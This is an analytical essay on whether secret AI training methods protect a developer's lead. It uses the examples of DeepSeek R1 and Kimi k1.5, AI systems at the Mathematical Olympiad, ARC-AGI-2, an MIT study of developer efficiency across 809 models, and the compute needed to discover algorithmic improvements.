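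The method later worked on a small model too. Guo and colleagues applied it to a different model with 7 billion parameters, which Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, and it solved 22.3 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems. Alibaba's own finished version had solved 7.9 per cent. The early verdict on small models was partly wrong, as it had been for the Manhattan Project's centrifuge, because the results partly reflected which two models DeepSeek had chosen. Guo and colleagues also say that their failures with other approaches do not prove those approaches incapable of producing a good reasoning model.

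These failures support the view that few approaches work. A capable team that had seen o1's announcement still spent time on two reasonable ideas that did not work for it, and it nearly missed the one that did.

### Two teams, one simple method

Moonshot AI arrived at much the same method. It reported training Kimi k1.5 by reinforcement learning without tree search, process reward models or a value function (a second network that predicts the final reward partway through an answer). Like DeepSeek, it sampled several attempts at each problem and compared each reward with the group's average. Kimi k1.5 solved 77.5 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems, about two percentage points below R1.

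Neither company could have copied the other's report, because the two reports appeared in the same week. The methods also differ in their details, as one would expect from separate work. Moonshot used another formula for updating the model, penalised answers that were longer than necessary and trained on pictures as well as text. Staff may have talked, since the two companies compete for the same Chinese researchers, but that would not explain everything the methods had in common.

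The two teams were not independent of OpenAI, though. Both had read the o1 announcement, with its hints about reinforcement learning and long chains of thought, and both knew the same published research. Their agreement is evidence that a good team with those hints will probably find the method, but it doesn't show how many teams would have found the method without the hints.

The exact formula doesn't seem to have mattered much. Guo and colleagues compared DeepSeek's formula with an older one, proximal policy optimization, which needs a value function about as large as the model. On a set of mathematics problems, the older method did considerably worse with one parameter at its usual value, but nearly as well after they changed it. DeepSeek's version needs less compute and less tuning, but a company that had never heard of it could still have built a reasoning model with more of both.

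Counting these formulas as separate routes would be misleading because they all need a strong pretrained model, problems with checkable answers and a great many attempts. The success of DeepSeek and Moonshot is mainly evidence that rivals can rediscover a method, as with Darwin and Wallace.

### Copied or discovered?

In late January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of service forbid, but it did not publish that evidence. The accusation could mean that DeepSeek used answers from ordinary models such as GPT-4o or reasoning from o1. Only training on o1's reasoning would explain how R1 learned to reason, and that would have been difficult because OpenAI hid it.

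DeepSeek answered in the peer-reviewed version of its paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. Guo and colleagues write that they pretrained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and did not deliberately include text from OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that some web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. They also say that V3-Base had seen a great deal of written-out reasoning, which helped it produce plausible attempts that reinforcement learning could then build on.

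Two facts make it less likely that R1-Zero got its ability from o1. Guo and colleagues give July 2024 as the cutoff for V3-Base's knowledge, two months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. The small mathematics model that reached 22.3 per cent came out in August 2024, so its training data could not have included o1's reasoning. That experiment is good evidence that the method works without o1's help, but weaker evidence about R1, which scored more than three times as high and started from a different model. Outsiders also have to rely on DeepSeek's own account of its training data.

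Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, wrote after R1's release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas that OpenAI had found while developing o1. OpenAI was accusing DeepSeek of misusing its models, so Chen had little reason to flatter the company. His remark and the accusation could both be true, since a company can discover a training method independently and still use a rival's outputs elsewhere.

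DeepSeek had also been working on the problem before o1. It published its group-relative method in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI's announcement, and used it to raise a small model's score on competition mathematics from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. It had not yet shown that the same method would produce gains of 60 points with a much larger model and far longer answers.

R1's low training compute, which some people took as a sign of copying, is poor evidence about where DeepSeek got its method for reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used comparatively little compute for the later training. Most of R1's compute went into its base model, V3-Base. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the standard approximation gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for that model. The tenfold difference,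 if real, is therefore mainly between V3-Base and GPT-4o.

### Is copying easier than inventing?

In late December 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it is relatively easy to copy something you know works, and extremely hard to do something new when you don't know whether it will. Whether the dates support him seems to depend on when DeepSeek is taken to have started. OpenAI released o1 about ten months after the first reports of Q*. DeepSeek released its preview ten weeks after o1, but nine months after its own paper of February 2024. Neither starting point is quite fair, because both companies had done earlier work and DeepSeek's progress became much faster after it had seen o1.

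Copying is easier when the follower can see the reasoning. Guo and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters that scored 47.0 per cent on the AIME after more than 10,000 rounds of reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6 per cent when it was trained instead on 800,000 examples prepared with R1. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, which stopped rivals from training on it in the same way and probably did more to protect its lead than keeping the formula secret.

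A second comparison is AlphaFold 2, which an academic team nearly reproduced in seven months. The team knew that it used attention, that it predicted a structure directly from the sequences of related proteins, and that part of the network handled rotations of a molecule consistently. Epoch AI estimates that the team's system, RoseTTAFold, took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half as much as AlphaFold 2, so some of its ten-point shortfall in accuracy may be due to compute. Epoch AI still guesses that AlphaFold 2 was more efficient. In that case the undisclosed details helped, but a small team achieved most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy without them.

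Both followers were already experts. The team behind RoseTTAFold had studied protein structure for decades, and DeepSeek had its own algorithm and was finishing a strong base model. Such people benefit most from an existence proof, because they can use it to decide which of their half-finished ideas deserves more effort. It would have done little for a company that still had to learn how to pretrain a large model. In 2023, according to Windows Central, Altman was asked in India about start-ups with about $10 million and replied that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models". R1 is not a counterexample to that claim, because DeepSeek's stated costs of about $6 million for the final training of V3 and R1 leave out failed experiments, salaries and the purchase of chips. Epoch AI also considers many claims about R1's cheapness overstated.

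In a June 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner forecast that the key breakthroughs would reach China in 12 to 24 months if nobody guarded them. OpenAI announced o1 three months later, and Chinese companies had their own reasoning models within six months of the essay, apparently without stealing anything. He was right that the method mattered but wrong, in this instance, about how long rivals would need. A defender of the forecast could answer that OpenAI gave away too much by announcing o1 when it did, though a company can hardly sell a model without revealing that it works.

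DeepSeek then published its method, which made the secret available to everyone else. Within four days of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley had used the same approach to teach a small model an arithmetic game. On 31 January 2025 Altman conceded that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). A leader with several capable followers can keep its own staff quiet and still lose the secret, because it can't control what the first successful follower publishes.

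## The Mathematical Olympiad: one result by several methods

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI built their reasoning models by much the same method, but developers have reached similar scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by two very different ones. The IMO is an annual contest in which school students try to solve six problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42, and graders mark the whole proof as well as the final answer.

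The contest is useful for comparing methods because every developer faces the same new problems on known dates, and scores are comparable whatever method a system uses. It is less useful for measuring how far ahead one developer is. A developer whose system could have won gold in August has to wait until the following July to show it, so two systems that succeed in the same year may have been ready many months apart.

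### Proofs that a program checks

Google DeepMind's 2024 entry wrote most of its proofs in Lean, a formal language precise enough for a program to check every step. A proof in Lean is usually a series of commands called tactics. For example, a proof that there is always a prime number larger than n might start with a tactic that defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. Lean applies the tactic and shows what is left to prove, or reports an error if the step is invalid. When nothing is left, the proof is correct.

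Few people write mathematics in Lean, so there is little to train on. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how they trained their system, AlphaProof, despite this shortage. They pretrained a transformer with 3 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then trained it on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. A version of Google's Gemini language model translated about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million Lean statements. A wrong translation did no harm, because it was still a precise statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. AlphaProof searched a tree of possible tactics for each statement and learned from the results that Lean had verified. For the hardest problems, it also practised on many variations of the problem.

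DeepSeek had failed to make tree search work for reasoning in ordinary text. Tree search probably worked in Lean because Lean checks each step and shows what remains to be proved. A technique can therefore fail in one method and be central to another, so a list of a rival's failures is most useful to a developer that uses the same method.

At the 2024 contest, AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five students solved. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language. Neither solved the two problems in combinatorics. Together they scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). But people had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up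 to three days.

ByteDance entered the 2025 contest with Seed-Prover, which also uses Lean. *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system builds a whole proof from smaller results and revises it using Lean's error messages, rather than searching tactic by tactic. In training, it was rewarded only if Lean accepted the proof. In the setting that uses the most computation, it proposes about 5,000 conjectures about a problem, tries to prove or disprove each one, and uses the most helpful results in the main proof. This process can take days. With a separate geometry program, the system solved four problems by the deadline and a fifth afterwards. ByteDance did this four months before Hubert and colleagues published AlphaProof's method in detail, though Google DeepMind had described the general approach in 2024.

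### Proofs in ordinary language

In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind entered general language models that read the problems as the students did and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Both scored 35 points within the students' time limit, solving problems 1 to 5 and failing on problem 6 (Willison, 2025). OpenAI announced its result on a Saturday and Google on the following Monday.

*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google trained its model by reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, gave it a collection of good solutions and some general hints about IMO problems, and had it explore several solutions in parallel. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OpenAI's entry as an experimental general-purpose reasoning model.

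No program like Lean can check proofs written in ordinary language. Comparing final answers with known ones, as DeepSeek did for R1, is not enough, because a bad argument can end in the right number and many problems require only a proof. Google didn't explain in its announcement how its model checked its work, but NVIDIA has published a full account of a system it entered in 2026.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes using language models as graders. Three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model first wrote 384 attempts at each problem. Two of the versions then each graded every attempt eight times, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with serious errors. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 grades were 1. Otherwise it revised the best attempts in response to the criticisms and graded them again, for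 up to eight rounds.

Similar models tend to miss the same errors, so agreement among all 16 grades is weaker evidence than it would be if the grades were independent. If each grade had an independent one-in-two chance of missing an error, all 16 would miss it about once in 65,000 times. During the contest, the system's own grades implied a score of about 32, and a separate jury of models later reached about the same total. The official graders awarded 30. The system and the jury had both given too much credit to the proofs for problems 3 and 6.

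### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The gold threshold was 29 points in 2024 and 2026 and 35 in 2025.

| Year | System | Proofs | Score | Time | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Formal | 28 | Up to three days | Two prominent mathematicians, by IMO rules |
| 2025 | ByteDance's Seed-Prover and geometry program | Formal | Four problems, a fifth after the deadline | Days for the hardest | Formal checking |
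| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | Ordinary language | 35 | Students' time limit | Former IMO medallists |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | Ordinary language | 35 | Students' time limit | IMO |
| 2026 | NVIDIA's Nemotron system | Ordinary language | 30 | Under 100 minutes a session | IMO |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | Not disclosed | 42 claimed | Organisers' deadline | IMO, according to press reports |
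| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | Language model, details not disclosed | 42 claimed | Organisers' deadline | IMO, according to the company |

Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social network RedNote, attracted a lot of attention by claiming perfect scores of 42 in 2026, which only seven of the 666 students achieved. NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reports that companies received the problems after the students had finished. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human help and that the organisers graded the solutions. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) also reports that the organisers graded both systems. But NDTV quotes only the companies on the scores. In 2025, by contrast, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, publicly confirmed Google's score. It is unclear whether the organisers have since publicly confirmed either company's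 2026 score.

Such a confirmation would cover only the answers. Luong and Lockhart note that the IMO's review of their entry did not cover the model or the process behind it. Neither Chinese company had published enough for outsiders to compare the models' size, the compute or the number of attempts, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026). The two results are therefore not yet evidence of another route.

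Deedy Das, an investor, reported perfect scores for four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the start-up Axiom Math. But Jurnalul says agents based on Anthropic's Claude did the grading, and NVIDIA's experience suggests such graders can be too generous on these problems. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter unofficial test in which incomplete proofs earned no credit and three past medallists reviewed the AI graders' reports. Claude Fable 5, a general model from Anthropic, still solved all six problems, but weaker models failed problem 3 in all eighteen of their runs. The score of Zhipu AI's GLM 5.2 rose from 20.7 points to 32.0, enough for gold, when the researchers changed only the program that managed its attempts.

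### How independent were the methods?

The formal and ordinary-language systems had much in common. Their developers started with transformers pretrained on text and improved them by reinforcement learning. The formal systems also relied on ordinary language models for some work. AlphaProof needed Gemini to translate its practice problems, and ByteDance used one of its general reasoning models to propose final answers before people translated the contest problems into Lean.

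The developers also borrowed from one another. Chen and colleagues cite AlphaProof as evidence that systems trained with Lean could solve very hard problems. NVIDIA used DeepSeek models to write its training proofs and judge its model's attempts, and based its rewards on DeepSeek's published work. At Google, Thang Luong led both AlphaGeometry 2 and an ordinary-language system in 2024, then led the ordinary-language entry in 2025.

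The systems differed mainly in how they checked proofs. Both methods would probably have failed if pretraining on text had taught models nothing useful about mathematics, but only the ordinary-language method would have failed if nobody had found a good enough way to grade proofs in ordinary language. Chen and colleagues call such grading extremely difficult, in the same paper that lists Gemini's better result. Lean's poor support for geometry was a problem only for the formal systems, and both Google and ByteDance had to build separate geometry programs.

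The systems also had trouble with different problems. The last problem ByteDance's system solved in 2025 was problem 1, which OpenAI's and Google's models had solved in time. Chen and colleagues found that some problems are fairly easy to reason about in ordinary language but hard to prove in Lean. But even two nearly identical systems can fail on different problems, so these differences are weaker evidence of independence than they look. Moshkov and colleagues found that a second version of their own model solved problems that the first could not, while doubling the first version's attempts added little.

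The two methods are best seen as routes that separate after pretraining. That separation still limited what Google could have gained from secrecy. Google had the best formal system in 2024, and hiding every detail might have slowed ByteDance, but it would not have stopped OpenAI, which reached a higher score a year later without Lean. Google had also tested an ordinary-language system on the 2024 problems alongside AlphaProof, and it entered a system of that kind the next year. The Olympiad results support Bostrom's idea of many paths better than the reasoning models do, because OpenAI did not need to rediscover Google's method.

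Keeping parts of the ordinary-language method secret may not have held off competitors for long either. According to Moshkov and colleagues, Huang and Yang also reached the gold standard in 2025, using models that were already public to check and revise the models' own proofs. NVIDIA officially won gold a year after OpenAI and Google first reached that standard, then released its trained models, data and code.

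Developers have since begun to combine the methods, as the Manhattan Project eventually did with its uranium plants. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) adds a model that turns an ordinary-language proof into an outline for Lean. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that reasons in ordinary language. Lean checks a formal version of the argument, and a model then judges whether the formal proof covers all of it. Lean cannot do this itself because it checks only the statement it receives.

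### Two high scores on ARC-AGI-2

Two results from February 2026 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids, look similar at first. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule, and has two guesses at the result for a new grid. On 3 February the organisers announced that a system by Johan Land, an independent researcher, had solved 72.9 per cent of a non-public set of the puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, whose preview version had scored 45.1 per cent, also reached a high score within days.

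Land's method was different. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that makes up to 29 attempts at each puzzle. It reasons about the grids as text in some attempts, looks at them as pictures in others, and writes a program to transform them in the rest. Three judges then read all the attempts together and choose the two best answers. They do not simply pick the most common answer, because on the hardest puzzles most attempts make the same mistake.

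But other companies' models did all the reasoning. Of the 29 attempts, 21 came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, seven from Google's Gemini 3 and one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.2 also did the judging. Land's system was therefore a different method but not an independent route. If OpenAI and Google had kept their models private, he would have had nothing to combine. His system also shared a base model, Gemini 3, with Google's own system.

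The short interval between the results is also misleading. Land submitted his system on 15 December 2025, fifty days before the announcement. His result does show that an outsider can use a developer's product to beat the developer's own score, even when the recipe is secret. GPT-5.2 Pro, the best single model on the list, had solved 54.2 per cent. Land expected this kind of advantage to shrink as the underlying models improved.

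### Why mathematics is a special case

Mathematics is unusually easy to check. A program can verify a formal proof regardless of how it was found. No such program exists for checking a model's decisions when it manages a business or chooses a research direction. A company may have to wait years to learn whether a decision was good, and experts may still disagree. The existence of several methods for learning from reliable checks therefore does not show that there are several routes to general ability.

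IMO problems are also easier to practise on than most research. *Seed-Prover 1.5* notes that contestants don't need to know particular research papers, while major advances in mathematics usually combine ideas from many of them. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several problems posed by Paul Erdős, and another AI system, Aristotle, translated the proofs into Lean. But *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes these problems as easy by research standards, and at least one had appeared in a Chinese team selection test in 2012.

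The ordinary-language results give some reason to expect the method to work elsewhere. NVIDIA's system won gold with graders that made mistakes, so a check doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Developers could try the same approach on legal arguments or business plans. But NVIDIA discovered its graders' shared mistake only because the IMO's experts marked the same proofs, and in many other fields no experts could settle the matter so clearly.

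## 809 language models: how much a developer's own methods explain

Each case so far concerns one method or a handful of systems. Mertens and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked for the effect of secret methods across 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. If a developer has a valuable secret, its models should regularly do better than other developers' models trained with the same compute.

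### How the study works

The researchers recorded each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, the harder version of the MMLU exam, corrected for lucky guesses. They then fitted this equation to the data:

ln( y / (1 − y) ) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder.

The left side is the log-odds of the score y. It is 0 at a score of 50 per cent and about 1.4 at 80 per cent, and it accounts for points being harder to gain near the top. C is compute. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which raises a score of 50 per cent to 69 per cent, but a score of 80 per cent only to 90. The period term measures what models released around the same time had in common, and stands for progress shared by the whole field. The developer term measures what one company's models had in common across all periods, which Mertens and colleagues call its "secret sauce".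 The remainder is everything else about an individual model that affects its score.

Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into a compute-efficiency factor. Shared progress added 0.69 between early 2023 and late 2024, so a developer at the end of that period needed about 7.5 times less compute (10^(0.69/0.79)) to reach the same score as one at the start. Microsoft's developer term is 1.41, which means its methods were 60.5 times as compute-efficient as those of small developers. Over the same years, the compute behind the best models grew about 5,000-fold.

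These factors are easier to compare as scores. For a model that scores 50 per cent, a factor of 7.5 adds 0.69 to the log-odds and raises the score to about 67 per cent. A factor of 60.5 adds 1.41 and raises it to about 80 per cent. A factor of 5,000 adds 2.92 and raises it to about 95 per cent.

### What the researchers found

Across all 809 models, compute explained 32 per cent of the differences in performance, the developer 14 per cent and the period about 7 per cent. The other 47 per cent went unexplained. Even within one major developer, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after allowing for compute and release date.

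The table shows the study's developer terms converted into factors relative to small developers. The last column gives 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors with the slope of 0.79 treated as exact.

| Developer | Factor | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 41 to 92 |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | 37 to 99 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 9 to 57 |
| xAI | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
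| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2 to 380 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 | 2 to 22 |
| Google | 6 | 2 to 19 |
| Meta | 5 | 1 to 23 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are among the companies whose secrets would interest a rival most, but we can't tell from the study whether their methods were better than a small developer's. It included few of their models, and those were very large, so a small error in the slope would change the companies' factors a lot.

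To see what drove progress at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They attribute 77 per cent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's to compute, hence their headline figure of 80 to 90 per cent. They also compared the first model to pass 15 per cent on the exam, Google's Flan UL2, with the smallest from a major developer to do so, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which took one-fiftieth of the compute. The table shows each term's contribution to the change in log-odds, with figures rounded.

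| Term | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Remainder | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

In the first comparison, compute accounted for more than the whole improvement. In the second, shared progress and the developers' own methods contributed about equally and made up for a large cut in compute.

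### Why both sides can cite it

Someone who doubts that a secret recipe protects a lead can point to the best models. If GPT-4.5 was ahead because of its size, a rival with enough chips could have matched it without learning anything from OpenAI. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to compute.

The small models support the view that secrets are valuable. At a threefold improvement a year, a factor of 60 is almost four years of progress, and Mertens and colleagues infer that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume. Such a secret can be worth a lot of money. A rival could match the score with a larger model, but larger models usually cost more to run.

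Neither finding shows how many routes there are. The study would count a method as shared progress whether somebody published it, everyone copied it from one company, or several companies discovered it at about the same time and all kept it secret. So the factor of 7.5 could come from any of these, and they have very different implications for a developer deciding what to hide.

### Doubts about the compute figures

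Companies with closed models rarely disclose how much compute they used. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues relied on a table by the analyst Alan Thompson, not the Thompson who co-wrote the study. Thompson (2026) estimates a model's size from prices, chip supplies, rumours and benchmark scores, including MMLU-Pro. This is partly circular, because a high score can raise the estimate of a model's size, and the study then finds that large models score well. When he lists a model at 2 trillion parameters, the true number may be from 1 to 4 trillion. Compute depends on parameters multiplied by tokens, so if the token count is equally uncertain, the compute estimate could be wrong by a factor of four.

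The figure for GPT-4.5 seems to be wrong by more than that. The study uses about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (10²⁷·⁶). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so even 100,000 of them running at top speed for 165 days would have performed only 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations. At 40 per cent of top speed, a common rate, Epoch AI's estimates imply a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.7 × 10²⁶. In its list of the largest models, Epoch AI gives an even lower figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵, which it labels as imprecise.

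On these estimates, the compute behind the best models grew by a factor of 80 to 700. If the slope stayed the same, compute would explain about 60 to 90 per cent of the rise in log-odds. The large negative remainder for GPT-4.5 would also shrink by half or disappear. Mertens and colleagues take that remainder as a sign that the model was inefficient by OpenAI's standards, but an inflated compute figure would also produce one.

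They did repeat the analysis without Thompson's figures and reported that compute still dominated. In that version, the best model was DeepSeek-V3, at 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP. But that figure is based on all of V3's parameters, not just those it uses for each token, and is eighteen times the 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculated earlier. V3's training time confirms that the study's figure is too high. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Even at top speed, DeepSeek's chips could have performed only about 10²⁵ operations in that time, or twice as many with less precise arithmetic.

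With the lower figure, V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. At a slope of 0.79, that difference explains about a quarter of the improvement between them. The same mistake could be why DeepSeek comes last in the table of developers, since overstating a model's compute makes its developer look inefficient.

Correcting all these figures would also change the slope, perhaps in favour of compute. The slope is only 0.47 among the larger half of the major developers' models, and overstated compute for the very largest would flatten it like this. But if 0.47 is the true slope, even a 5,000-fold increase in compute explains only about two-thirds of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Compute clearly mattered a great deal at the frontier, but the figure of 80 to 90 per cent is much less certain than it sounds.

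### What the developer term measures

A high developer factor doesn't have to come from a secret. Microsoft published papers about its small Phi models, which learned partly from text that larger models had written. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and then training the smaller version to imitate the original. The study counts only the compute for that last step. Training the original on 8 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, several times the compute used to train Flan UL2. The 50-fold saving is therefore available only to a company that already has a large model to learn from.

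The study can also underestimate the effect of real secrets. It gives each developer one factor for the whole two and a half years, so if a company discovered something in 2024, its factor would include only part of the effect, and the rest would go into the remainder. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge this and say they had too few models to let the factors change over time. And if a secret method saves more compute at larger scale, as the transformer did, the equation counts part of the saving as an effect of scale.

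The sample also contains fewer than 809 independent cases, because 770 of the entries are built on only 211 base models. The results also depend on the choice of exam. A developer can raise its MMLU-Pro score by training on similar questions, which would look like a better recipe. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with a set of hard mathematics problems and found that compute accounted for 73 to 75 per cent of performance at the frontier. The gap in efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from 41-fold to 186-fold, and they suggest that some developers may have concentrated on mathematics. Other changes to the analysis, such as dividing time into quarters, made little difference.

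### After March 2025

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they didn't know how much compute the models used while answering. When they included these models, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, although it was still the largest factor.

Reasoning methods became more important soon after the sample ended. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute. Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much on pretraining as on later training. Epoch AI estimates that with reasoning methods, a developer could cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its hypothetical example, a company that had been spending $200 million on pretraining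 and $2 million on later training could now spend $20 million and $2 million.

A change of method therefore did more for GPT-5 than additional training compute, which is unexpected given the study's results for the frontier. But the basic method was no longer secret by then, because DeepSeek had published its version in January. The reduction in compute also applied only to the final training run. Epoch AI thought GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments were included, and expected training runs to grow again when developers had learned to use reasoning methods at a larger scale.

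### What it costs to find an improvement

A secret is safer if rivals lack the compute to run the experiments needed to rediscover it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute such experiments took for 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each improvement, it adds up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

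| Improvement | Year | Compute for experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, for dividing compute between parameters and tokens | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Multi-head latent attention, which saves memory | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to look several tokens ahead | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ |

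A single H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed could complete the transformer experiments in little more than a day. The entry that needed the most compute used about 1 per cent of what Meta used to train the largest Llama 3 model. Nine of the 36 entries required hardly any calculation, because they were mostly ways of doing the same arithmetic more efficiently. Several of those nine, however, had to run on hundreds or thousands of chips at once to show that they worked. Universities contributed seven of the improvements.

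Barnett used these figures to ask whether a government could slow such research by limiting compute. A limit set at the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or at eight H100 chips, would still have allowed about half of the improvements. He concludes that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow a rival country's progress in methods by much. The figures also suggest that many companies have enough compute to discover such improvements themselves.

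This is becoming less true. Excluding improvements that needed almost no compute, the compute used to develop a new improvement grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trend continues, a typical improvement will require 10²⁴ FLOP of experiments by 2028. That is still only a hundredth to a tenth of the compute developers used to train a leading model in 2025.

Barnett's figures also leave out failed ideas, because they count only the experiments published with successful ones. If one idea in twenty works and each costs the same to test, finding one that works costs twenty times as much as testing it. OpenAI's spending shows that the difference can be large. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Even at the top of Epoch AI's ranges for chips, days and prices, GPT-4.5's final training run cost only about $1.2 billion.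 The catalogue also excludes any methods that closed companies kept secret, which may have been more expensive to find.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that every leading company regularly discovers ways to save compute. Most reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2, some by about 2, and a very few by about 10. If all the companies keep making such discoveries, the advantages they gain from small savings will partly cancel out, even if their discoveries are different, and only the rare tenfold saving would put a company clearly ahead.

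The essay doubts Amodei's estimate that such savings add up to about a fourfold improvement each year. It argues that he probably counts some gains twice, for example when engineers restore efficiency that a company lost by connecting more chips. It also compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a public program that now produces an equally good model for $73. Its rough guess is that this 600-fold saving comes from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning methods (5), better use of the chips (2.5) and better data (8). If that is right, a developer may gain more from hiding how it selects its data than from hiding its architecture.

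### Llama 3 and the plain recipe

An older, less formal argument against valuable secrets dates from July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B with its weights and a detailed report. The model was an ordinary transformer trained by well-known methods on a great deal of data, yet it came close to the best models of the day. Some observers concluded that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could not have had secrets worth much more than a factor of two or three, because with similar compute they would otherwise have been far ahead.

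The argument's weak point is its assumption that the models used similar compute. Epoch AI lists both Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it calculated the first figure from Meta's published details and inferred the second from GPT-4o's benchmark scores. The figures match largely because the models performed about equally well, so we can't conclude from them that OpenAI had no better recipe. The argument also covers only released models. OpenAI announced o1 seven weeks after Llama 3.1 405B came out, so it must already have had a valuable secret when people were saying that nobody did.

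Some evidence suggests that unpublished know-how was worth more in earlier years. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reader's reply to the essay that quotes Amodei, compares Gopher, which Google's DeepMind built in 2021, with Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, two openly documented model families from 2023. Gopher performed better for its compute, although the later developers had two more years of public research to draw on and, in the reader's view, made no obvious mistakes. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that DeepMind knew things about training that outsiders had not worked out two years later.

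Meta's plain recipe also turned out to be far from the best available. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, which performed as well as Llama 3.1 405B or better. Meta had used 30.84 million chip-hours, eleven times as many as DeepSeek, on better chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, but if they are roughly right, its better recipe improved efficiency about as much as one of the rare tenfold discoveries Amodei describes. Meta could match V3's performance without that recipe because it had enough chips. DeepSeek described its recipe in a public technical report when it released the model.

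## Claude Mythos Preview: how soon rivals matched a restricted model

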